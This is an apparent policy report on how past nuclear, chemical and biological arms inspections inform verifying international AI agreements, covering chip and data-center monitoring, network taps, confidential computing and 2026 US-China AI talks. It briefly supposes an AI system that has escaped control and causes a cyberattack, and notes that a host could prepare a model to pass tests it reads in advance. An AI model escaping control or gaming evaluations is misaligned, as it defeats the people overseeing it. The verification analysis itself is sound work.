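New START was an agreement between two nuclear powers about their own weapons, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly inspects civilian plants in countries that have promised never to build nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a state without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material and let the agency check the accounts. Inspectors measure the material at each plant and compare it with the records of what has come in and gone out. They also check the building's layout and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. If a plant's records show 100 kilograms of plutonium and the inspectors can find only 92, someone has to explain the missing 8 kilograms.

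Baker calls these safeguards "a mountain of compromises". States argued over where in the supply chain the checks should begin, and the major uranium producers opposed safeguards on mining. Japan pressed for especially strict rules against disclosure to protect its industrial secrets. Poorer countries worried that new measures would use up money meant for technical assistance. Some states feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and the nuclear-armed states eased that fear by offering to open their own commercial plants to inspection.

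Safeguards agreements limit the IAEA to the minimum information it needs. Its cameras do not send live pictures out of the plant. An IAEA report that Baker cites found no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970 and no complaint of one from any inspected government. The agency was assessing its own record, but governments that suspected a leak would have had reason to complain.

The largest compromise concerned secret sites. The standard agreements of the 1970s gave inspectors regular access to the plants a state had declared but very little ability to look for others. Baker collects several explanations from specialists, most offered with little evidence. Negotiators may have expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, or thought that few states could build all the facilities a bomb requires. They also seem to have regarded a general right to search as politically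 impossible.

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had nearly built a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones the IAEA had been visiting. The agency then began to use powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear work. It also wrote the Additional Protocol, an agreement that each state can choose to accept. The protocol lets inspectors visit a much wider range of nuclear-related places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to go anywhere else in the country, but there they must take environmental samples first and may look around only if the samples do not settle the question. A state that says it cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way.

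By 2021, 132 states had accepted both agreements. Even with this broad access, the agency was still working out whether 60 of them had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Baker finds no case of a state acquiring nuclear weapons while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal before it acquired them. No state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under full safeguards. This is fairly good evidence that inspections work at declared sites. The record is much worse for secret sites. Under the older agreements, inspectors missed hidden facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

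The Additional Protocol has had only one serious test, in Iran, where samples from three undeclared sites contained processed uranium. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021 and suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites.

### Chemical factories and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. Its inspectors visit private factories as well as military sites. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses, so the convention sorts chemicals into lists by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A plant that handles enough of a chemical on the middle list can receive at most two routine inspections a year, with 48 hours' notice. At the plants that destroyed old weapons, inspectors were present whenever work was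 under way. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state cannot refuse. No nuclear treaty contains this right. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if at least 31 of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours.

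Managed access made this tolerable. Under it, the host may shield unrelated secrets but must still answer the question about chemical weapons. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It can limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, and have inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. It can also keep the team outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country, though inspectors can watch the exits during that time. If the host holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation.

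In 1984 the United States proposed challenge inspections that gave states far less room to shield sites from inspectors. It later backed away from that position, as it did over missile plants, after considering what foreign inspectors might see at its own secret sites. American law now lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, and inspectors may need a warrant if a site's owner objects.

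No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. A government that did so might have to reveal how it had learned of the violation, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The accused state could also respond with a demand of its own. When Syria used chemical weapons, other members relied on fact-finding missions instead and eventually suspended some of its rights. The routine inspections are good evidence that states and companies will accept outsiders in commercial plants. The challenge inspection is much weaker evidence, because states have agreed to it but none has had to undergo one.

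### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no further revision would make it acceptable, which ended the negotiations.

American officials objected mainly that the protocol would not catch a determined cheater and that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Wasil and colleagues emphasize the concern about proprietary information. American drug companies had campaigned against routine visits for years, because a competitor could profit from a single strain of microbe or a glimpse of a production process. Commercial secrecy was probably not the only motive, since the government was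 also running secret projects to study defenses against biological weapons, some of which became public that September.

Both objections can be true in biology, where a visit can be too weak and too revealing at the same time. A vat that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a small quantity is enough to start a new batch. An inspector could therefore learn a company's methods without learning whether anyone nearby was making weapons.

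American chemical companies, by contrast, helped design the inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention and supported its ratification. Inspectors would be looking for listed substances, often in large quantities. Companies could also have lost trade if the United States had stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. The biological protocol had no comparable penalty for countries that did not join.

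### Iraq and the use of inspectors as spies

The inspectors sent to Iraq in 1991 had wider powers than any others described here. The UN Security Council had made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to verify it alongside the IAEA. Formally, UNSCOM's teams could go anywhere in Iraq without notice and take away any document. They supervised the destruction of large numbers of missiles and chemical weapons.

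Iraq had no legal right to withhold anything from inspectors, but it delayed teams at the gate and kept them out of particular buildings. Some of the resulting compromises resembled managed access. In February 1998, for example, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan agreed with Iraq that senior diplomats would accompany inspectors to eight presidential sites.

Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications, and unnamed American officials confirmed much of this. Some of the eavesdropping had a legitimate purpose, since UNSCOM wanted to hear Iraqi officers arranging to move forbidden material before a visit. But it was also a clear case of the transparency-security tradeoff, because the units that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the same conversations could help his enemies.

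The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing. The targets included the security organizations whose buildings the inspectors had tried to enter. Iraq did not admit inspectors again until November 2002. By then the UN had replaced UNSCOM, which had borrowed many of its experts from governments, with a new commission that employed its own staff. By making this change, the UN acknowledged that Iraq's complaint had some substance, even though Iraq had also lied to the inspectors for years.

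### Open Skies, for a while

The 1992 Treaty on Open Skies let members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's entire territory. The host could restrict a flight for safety reasons but not to protect national security. The host could also inspect the aircraft beforehand. The cameras had to be of a kind any member could buy, with a resolution no finer than 30 centimeters, which was enough to tell a tank from a truck. Any member could obtain the pictures from any flight for the cost of copying them.

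Each country had to accept up to a fixed number of flights a year. The limit for the United States was 42, but in 2005 Russia and Belarus, which shared a quota, requested two and no other country requested any. All members together made 74 flights in 2004.

The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights near the border with Georgia and refused one over a military exercise in 2019. The treaty mainly benefited countries without good satellites, so the United States gave up very little by leaving. Russia left in December 2021, partly because the remaining members would not guarantee to keep their pictures from the Americans. It had accepted the same flights for almost 20 years, so its complaint was about who would see the pictures. The other 32 members have stayed.

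### What separates acceptance from refusal

The cases differ in several ways at once, as a rough comparison shows.

| Arrangement | Shared interest in a limit | Reciprocal | Easy to separate what inspectors check | Commercial secrets at risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few | Inspections ran their full 13 years |
| New START | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few | Inspections worked for nine years, then stopped |
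| IAEA safeguards | In most states | No | Mostly | Some | Widely accepted, sometimes evaded |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | In most states | Yes | Partly | Many | Routine inspections accepted, challenges never tried |
| Biological protocol | Officially | Yes | No | Very many | Rejected |
| UNSCOM in Iraq | No | No | No | Few | Imposed and obstructed |
| Open Skies | No limit to check | Yes | No, covered whole territories | Few | The two largest members left |

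A shared interest in the limit being inspected seems close to necessary. In every arrangement that worked for long, at least most members had this interest, while Iraq's leaders lacked it. But it is not sufficient, because a government can value a limit and still refuse inspectors. Russia, for example, offered to keep New START's limits for another year without readmitting them.

Reciprocity seems to matter most between rivals of similar strength. States without nuclear weapons accepted IAEA inspections even though the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty volunteered only some of their civilian plants for inspection. Neither side would have accepted the missile treaties on those terms. Reciprocity also gives each side an easy way to retaliate, as the United States did when it withheld its own data from Russia.

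The best explanation for why chemical inspections succeeded and biological ones did not is that inspectors could separate what they were checking from everything else in the chemical case but not in the biological one. Both conventions covered industry and had the support of most governments. Commercial secrecy alone did not prevent an agreement on chemicals, because inspectors could make their checks without learning most of what a company wanted to hide.

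UNSCOM had enormous powers because Iraq had been defeated in war, but Iraq cooperated very little. A change of leadership helps explain when states accept inspection. The Soviet Union's military secrets were as sensitive in 1986 as in 1982, but Gorbachev was more willing to risk some of them. South Africa's government had decided to give up its nuclear weapons, and it helped the IAEA verify that it had done so. Leadership can also have the opposite effect, as when the first Trump administration took the United States out of both the INF Treaty and Open Skies.

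Inspections under New START ended because of the dispute over Ukraine, not because of any of these factors. The Federation of American Scientists thinks governments can no longer keep arms control separate from such disputes, and notes that China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over American trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan. It sees little chance that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's territory soon, and suggests that states verify limits with satellites and other remote sensors instead. The same disputes could disrupt an AI inspection agreement between these powers, even a well-designed one.

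### Two claims about AI

Under the missile treaties, the Soviet Union and then Russia let American inspectors live beside a working missile plant for 13 years, and later both countries opened the front ends of their nuclear missiles to each other's inspectors. These cases disprove the claim, sometimes made by people who doubt that AI agreements are possible, that states never accept intrusive inspection of anything vital to their security.

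When states had a choice, they accepted intrusion with clear boundaries, such as a list of sites, a minimum size or a count of covered objects. They have been much more reluctant to accept a general search. Of the arrangements in regular use, the Additional Protocol comes closest to a general search, but it restricts what inspectors may do at a site that the state has not declared. The challenge inspection goes further, but nobody has used it.

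The IAEA's full safeguards do not apply to the states with the most advanced weapons, which is one obstacle to simply copying the agency for AI. An AI agency built the same way would inspect most of the world thoroughly, but it would inspect the United States and China, which have the most capable developers, only where they volunteered.

Nuclear accounting also depends on following a physical material. It can reveal that plutonium has been removed from a plant, but it couldn't reveal that a model has been copied, because the original stays in place. The method suits chips much better than models because chips can be counted.

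Baker limits the comparison to chips for this reason. The proposal is to build mechanisms into advanced chips to record what the chips do, and to send inspectors to confirm that the chips are present and that nobody has tampered with them. Baker then takes the objections that states raised to nuclear inspections and asks whether each would be worse for AI. Baker counts an objection as manageable if some nuclear inspection system faced one at least as serious, was adopted anyway and worked.

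Judged by what states have already accepted, much of the problem looks manageable. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear missiles, which is a precedent for disclosing the locations of data centers, though governments might not want to. Rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centers would cost about the same as the nuclear safeguards states already accept, or less. Secrecy would also be manageable if engineers first develop ways to check a chip's work without exposing the data on it. That is a large condition, since Ansari's 2026 survey found that the hardware needed to withstand a hostile state still required research.

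Baker's method also has a weakness, because it considers the objections one at a time. Nuclear safeguards overcame objections about commercial secrecy in civilian plants, and the missile treaties overcame objections about military secrecy between rivals. A data center that serves both companies and armed forces would raise both objections at once, and no nuclear system had to deal with both at full strength. Baker also expects that states will only accept less burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons as long as they consider AI the less urgent threat.

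Baker advises starting with a limited system that states can easily strengthen later, as the IAEA did. The agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors. During the 1960s they grew to cover all of a state's declared nuclear plants. The agency gained wider powers to look for secret plants only in the 1990s, after Iraq had nearly built a bomb.

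## Whether the inspected party can control what is learned

Russia knew what American inspectors would see when they counted its warheads, because it had covered them to hide their design. An AI data center has no equally simple way to hide its secrets, because the chips an inspector wants to check also hold the model, the code and the customers' data. Researchers are trying to build an equivalent of the warhead cover for data centers. If they succeed, the inspected party could prove that it is complying while revealing much less than it would to an inspector on site.

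### Demonstrable control and filterability

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman argues that hosts will more readily accept a monitoring tool that offers "demonstrable control" over information. Control means that the two sides can set limits on what the tool reveals, for instance by fixing a camera's resolution, where it points and when it is on. The control is demonstrable if the host can confirm that the tool stays within those limits. A human inspector meets each condition only partly. The host can decide where the inspector goes and for how long, but it can't stop the inspector from looking around. Even if the host confiscates the inspector's notes, it can't find out what the inspector remembers.

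A sophisticated instrument may fail the test even if it collects only what the treaty allows. To prove the instrument's limits, the inspecting side might have to explain how it works, which could reveal technical secrets. Old and widely understood tools are therefore easier to accept. Vaynman rates AI analysis very poorly on this criterion because governments would keep their algorithms secret, and a host could not tell what those algorithms might extract from its data.

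Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, extends the idea to a whole inspection system and calls it "filterability". The system has to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the host has to be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed.

A promise of confidentiality does not meet that requirement, because the host cannot check whether the inspectors are keeping it. The IAEA seems to have kept such promises, but it mostly inspects civilian plants, on behalf of many governments. Hosts inspected by a rival have had to expect spying. According to Vaynman, American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence role, which both governments quietly accepted. In the missile treaties, physical limits on what inspectors could see provided much of the protection, but software has no such limits unless someone builds them.

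### Following one training run

Harack and colleagues give the fullest design for this. It puts simple monitoring equipment in the host's data center and adds a second data center, preferably in a neutral country, which both sides inspect and jointly control. The host sends its records to the second data center, which runs agreed checks on them and releases only the results.

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations, and a host declares a run that used 10,000 chips for 60 days. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. The other side wants to confirm this, but the host does not want to reveal the model, the training data or the code.

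1. Before the run, inspectors from both sides confirm which chips are in the building and how cables connect them. They install seals and sensors that would reveal tampering but do not record what the chips compute.
2. During the run, the monitoring equipment produces cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string calculated from a file. It does not reveal the file's contents, but anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the string and confirm that nobody has altered anything. The host keeps the full records, including snapshots of the model as it develops, and the other side gets only the commitments.
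3. After the run, the host sends encrypted records to the neutral data center, where computers recalculate the commitments and reject any record that does not match.
4. The computers repeat parts of the training and compare the results with the host's snapshots. They also confirm that the model started from fresh random weights, since a run that continued an earlier one would have a larger true total.
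5. Both sides receive the answer, "below the limit", and the neutral data center deletes the host's records.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a related design from 2026, proposes checking a random sample. The host has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the checkers will pick, as in the warhead counts under New START. If 1% of the records are false and the checkers recognize every false record they draw, 300 random checks have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing them all. Recognizing a false record is harder in practice, because the same training can give slightly different numbers on different hardware. The two sides therefore have to agree on how much mismatch to tolerate.

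Repeating the declared training shows that it took place, but the chips might also have done something else. The host therefore still needs compute accounting to show that too little chip time is left for a forbidden run. Neither check would cover chips at a hidden site, which inspectors would need to find using satellites, customs data and chip tracking.

The inspection result also arrives after the model exists. Daley notes that if inspectors detect a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the other side gets "information, not a warning". Harack and colleagues suggest that the equipment could encrypt the finished model with a key from each side, so that the host could not use it until the model passed inspection. But the other side could withhold its key over a minor dispute, and if the agreement collapsed, the host would have to train the model again. A government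 that objects to remote shutdown of its chips would probably object to two-key encryption too.

### What each side has to trust

Harack and colleagues describe two ways of producing the commitments. One relies on confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that hides code and data from everyone, including the chip's operator, and attests to which code ran. Under a treaty between the United States and China, Lawfare explains, one country could run an agreed program on its private data, and the other would see only the result but could be sure that the right program had run on the right data.

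The other way relies on network taps, devices that read the signals on a cable. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, notes that engineers can add them to any existing data center. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every data-carrying wire between a group of chips and the outside world. The taps would compute commitments to all the data that passed, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any commitment. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that this supplies raw evidence and leaves others to judge compliance.

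With taps in place, only the neutral data center strictly needs confidential computing, so the host could train its models on older chips or on chips from a manufacturer the other side distrusts.

| Part of the scheme | What the host has to trust | What the other side has to trust | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | They reveal nothing about the records | They cover all the relevant data | Established cryptography |
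| Network taps | They send out nothing except commitments | No cable bypasses them | Early pilots |
| Confidential computing | The chip hides the host's records | The chip's attestations are genuine | On sale, but weak against physical attack |
| Neutral data center | Nobody can copy the host's records | Nobody can read or alter its tests | Proposal |
| Tests of models | They look only for violations | They catch violations | Early |

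The neutral data center is the weakest part, because it would hold the secrets of both sides. Harack and colleagues cite research indicating that few institutions, if any, can withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. They wrote in 2025 that some of the security problems had no publicly known solution. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". The facility only needs to run checks, so it could be small and have no connection to outside networks, which would help. Each side might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy the machines in an emergency.

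Harack and colleagues think that, with serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules about data centers within a few years, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that states could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing anything else, could in principle replace the neutral data center, but they still take far too much computation for models of this size. The scheme also works better for training than for use. On its own, it cannot cover models that use outside tools such as the internet, as many AI agents now do, because data can enter and leave through those tools.

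### Trials in 2026

Companies have begun to build parts of such a system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot in which Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips so that it can rerun and check the chips' computations. Amodo is also working on power analysis and ways to wipe a machine's memory. On July 28, 2026, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

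Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a stricter test. The startup is installing monitoring equipment on two servers, each with eight H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute, which will keep using them for its normal work. The equipment is supposed to establish where the chips are, how the institute is using them and which model is loaded on them. The institute's security team will attack the equipment without showing Lucid its plan in advance. Lucid and the institute have agreed to publish the results even if the equipment fails.

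One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computation from power use with an error of no more than 10%. That would be accurate enough to show that a run at a fifth of the limit complied, but the two sides could still dispute whether a run that the host declared at 95% of the limit had exceeded it.

Lucid says that its equipment is not good enough for a treaty. It does not know how to get from 16 chips to 100,000, and expects the hardest part to be installing so many devices and making sure each installation is sound. It cites a review by Amodo that grades several necessary parts of the technology "not on track", including the security of the servers that would rerun a host's work. The review found that nobody had started testing those reruns by attacking them. The trial's host is cooperative, so even a good result would provide little evidence of how the equipment would work against a state that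 wanted to cheat.

A small but growing field studies how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss the problem, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers researchers free space to try out monitoring equipment in a working data center in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their findings, but does not guarantee them AI chips.

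### Doing without the new technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for immature technology. Inspectors could visit data centers now, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none leave. This requires no cryptography, and a host can predict fairly well what a camera pointed at a doorway will record.

They also propose limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections would be fast enough to send users text answers but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to confirm the arrangement, but would not need to see any code. Harack and colleagues note an estimate from the same work that such arrangements could make a forbidden run about 100 times more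 expensive. The host gives up flexibility instead of information, since the limit also hampers large training runs that the treaty permits and is hard to adjust if the threshold changes.

Resident inspectors could make sure that such arrangements stay in place. AI chips fail often, and every repair is a chance to change the hardware, so an inspector from the other side might have to be present for repairs. Inspectors are a much worse choice for examining models and code, because their memories can't be wiped afterwards and they couldn't learn much from the largest files without software. Microsoft and Huawei have let governments examine source code in tightly controlled premises, but a frontier model is probably a more tempting secret to steal.

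Harack and colleagues would use human assessors mainly when the automated checks give an unclear result. An assessor would work inside the neutral data center, see only what the host had agreed to show, and send out a single yes or no. Afterward the assessor might have to stay out of government and AI companies for some years. In an extreme case the assessor could live in isolation for years, though Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most situations.

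Sealed records are an easier compromise. The host could hand over commitments to the records now, keep the records itself, and open them only if a dispute arose or after they had become less sensitive. Hosts generally prefer a long delay, because a year after a training run its methods may no longer be worth stealing. Inspecting states prefer a short one, because by then it may be too late to remedy a violation. Sealing also only postpones the need for a trusted reader, since someone has to read the records once they are opened.

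*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends interviews with staff and protected channels for whistleblowers, because states could set them up quickly. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They give the host less control over what is learned than any other method here, since an employee who reports a violation can reveal other secrets too. That is a reason to keep such channels confidential and limited to the terms of the agreement.

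People and cameras may be enough to count chips and check cables, but they are poorly suited to determining what the chips computed.

### Checking the checkers

The host may reasonably suspect that a monitoring tap sends out more than commitments, and the other side may reasonably suspect that the host has altered it. One solution is for neither side to rely on the other's devices. *A system overview* describes a design in which each side uses small devices that it independently trusts, and calculations are repeated on several different kinds of machine. Harack and colleagues suggest installing one device from the host, one from the other side and one from a third party, with an automatic alert if their commitments differ. Only the host's device would keep the full data. *If you can't trust then verify* proposes splitting the signal at the edge of the building so that both sides can process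 it on their own computers. This early-stage design gives up some secrecy for simplicity.

Duplicate devices protect the other side better than they protect the host, which still has to make sure that a rival's equipment cannot leak. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping the devices simple enough to inspect or build together, publishing the designs, and paying anyone who finds a flaw. In the early 1960s, the United States similarly shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without giving away weapon secrets. They warn that a partner could hide a backdoor in jointly developed equipment, but still think verification research may be one of the more suitable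 subjects for cooperation.

Such work can start before a treaty exists. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast to wait that long, and suggests short rounds of testing that could begin in parallel national or unofficial exercises.

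The tests that the equipment runs are harder to check than the equipment. A host that can read the tests in advance can prepare its model to pass them, but a host that can't read them can't be sure they are used only to find violations. Harack and colleagues would let each side run its own checks on the other's hidden material and call in a human assessor if a dispute remained. But someone has to write those checks too, so each side eventually has to accept some risk. The risk is fairly small for a limit on the size of training runs, because counting operations does not require a secret method. Enforcing a rule against dangerous capabilities would depend much more on secret tests.

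### Many small answers, stored for years

Even a perfect system must release its answers, and an inspector can combine them to learn more than any single answer reveals. A yes-or-no reply can halve the number of possibilities, so 20 well-chosen questions can identify one possibility among about a million. If the inspector could choose the threshold each time, it could ask whether a run exceeded 5 × 10²⁵ operations, then 2.5 × 10²⁵, and soon know the size quite closely. If a treaty fixes one threshold in advance, the inspector learns far less.

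Harack and colleagues describe this danger in checks on electricity grids. A state that could compare its own estimates with a host's secret records might word its questions so that the replies revealed where large power users were. The host might also learn from the questions how much the other state already knew.

Daley wants a technical body to measure how much information a system leaks when someone repeats questions or combines the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but this does not show that a whole system would be safe against a hostile state. No safeguard inside the system can stop a rival from combining the answers with its own satellite images. The two sides could at least hide the timing of training runs by reporting results on fixed dates, whether or not a run had just ended.

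The design deals better with data that a rival might store and analyze later. The other side keeps only commitments and results, and the host can send the neutral data center only the records the checkers ask for. The remaining danger is that someone copies those records before they are deleted. Encryption would protect a stolen copy only until someone could break it, which might be too soon for military secrets.

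### Data centers with military users

Harack and colleagues suggest that armed forces unwilling to reveal where their chips are could put them in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect and seal each container at a joint facility, and the host could then move it to a secret location. Equipment inside would keep reporting whether the container had been opened and whether the chips' work followed the rules, while the host's network disguised where the reports came from.

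They call this idea highly speculative. Sensor readings might reveal a container's location, and a container with broken chips would have to go back for another inspection or run at reduced capacity. Armed forces might also refuse any check on what the chips compute. A more modest version would let the containers run finished models but keep all training in large data centers at known locations.

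The alternative is to exempt some military chips, and the risk depends on how many. With the figures used earlier, 2,000 exempt chips could do about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, a quarter of the limit. With 20,000, a state could pass the limit in less than five months without any inspector noticing. A small exemption could therefore be safe, but the other side would still need a way to confirm how many chips it covered.

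## What the United States and China have shown they might accept

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to let the other inspect its AI models, chips or data centers. In 2026 their leaders agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. An American official said they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. Researchers and company leaders have proposed going much further, and one draft treaty would give foreign inspectors continuing physical access to AI chips.

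### Three summits

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and they met again in Shenzhen in November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In May they set up two boards, one for trade and one for investment, and agreed to build what both governments call a relationship of strategic stability. The two governments made their formal arrangements on AI in September.

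The seventh item in China's official list of results from that visit, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is about AI. It establishes a China-U.S. AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has a nearly identical passage, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), except that it refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

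Neither text gives either side a right to inspect anything. The passages on AI don't define an incident or oblige either government to report one. Both governments have agreed to talk, and each will decide what to tell the other. Talking can still help in a crisis, when one side needs to know whether a cyberattack was deliberate or caused by an AI system that had escaped control. But a channel may not lead to inspections soon. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and took another 24 years to agree to inspect each other's missile plants.

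Both governments promised a "next exchange" on AI around November, which implies that they had already held at least one. The Korea Times took the next exchange to be the Shenzhen summit. If so, it was part of an hour-long meeting on November 19 that also covered trade and Iran. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

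The American account was more specific. The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in any military decision that uses AI, and that no major operation should begin without it. The Straits Times reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The White House had not yet published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared, so the evidence for this agreement at that point was a television interview.

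It would also be very hard to verify. An officer who takes one second to approve a strike that a computer has recommended is formally involved. To find out whether the officer really made the decision, an inspector would have to watch a military command system in use, which neither country is likely to allow. The closest the two governments have come to a shared limit on AI would therefore rest largely on trust.

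### What each side says about cooperation

Chinese officials consistently favor cooperation in general terms. According to News India Times' *China and US must hold line of no conflict, no confrontation* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human supervision when he was at the White House in September, and described healthy competition as a race in which each country tries to catch up with the other. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, also favors dialogue. These statements leave open whether China would let foreigners check its compliance with anything.

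China has also complained that the United States is trying to hold it back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development and said this would eventually require coordination with China, but he also wanted to keep restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

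Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that his measures could slow China enough to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the paper that this contradicted Amodei's call for cooperation. The two aims are not strictly contradictory, because a country with a larger lead can slow down with less fear of being overtaken. Anthropic has separately argued that democracies should lead so that they can shape the rules for AI. But a Chinese official who reads both arguments has good reason to ask whether inspectors would be checking compliance with a shared limit or enforcing an American advantage. In WYSO's report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute similarly asks what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States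 restricts China's access to the chips.

American officials emphasize staying ahead of China. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed calls for his administration to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead, and that on the day of the Shenzhen meeting he said the United States opposed global regulation of AI. Bessent said keeping the technological lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes an interview in which Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might not pause too.

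Inspection could in principle address Vance's doubt. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, disagrees because he thinks nobody can verify commitments about AI. That is too sweeping a claim about the technology, since inspectors can already count chips and could confirm that a data center is switched off. His claim is much stronger for commitments about what a model can do or how quickly research is advancing.

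American analysts outside government also disagree. Some support only exchanging safety practices, which requires no access. Others, including the National Institute for Public Policy, reject the arms control model entirely.

Another American grievance, over distillation, affects what kind of access companies might offer. Distillation means querying a model many times and using its answers to train another. In September the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distill American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. Whoever is right, the dispute makes it harder to accept even an inspection that only lets evaluators send questions to a model. An evaluator from the rival country would never see the model's weights, but the answers might still help a developer at home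 copy some of its abilities. The company could limit the number of questions, but the test would then be less thorough.

### How much access the proposals demand

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint US-Chinese paper, appeared five days after the Shenzhen meeting. It argues that governments should turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, "AI should remain under human control" is too vague to verify, but someone could check whether a developer tested a specific model for specific abilities before releasing it.

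Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to verification. Roughly, oversight-based approaches rely on people and institutions, proof-based approaches on technical evidence that the other side can check for itself, and infrastructure-based approaches on monitoring chips and data centers. The choice affects how much a host has to reveal. Under oversight, for instance, each government could inspect its own companies and share the findings, so no foreigner would have to enter a building. The other government would then have to trust the inspectors as well as the companies. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that acceptable arrangements will need more research and testing. Their paper is good evidence that experts from both countries can discuss verification in some detail, but it commits neither government.

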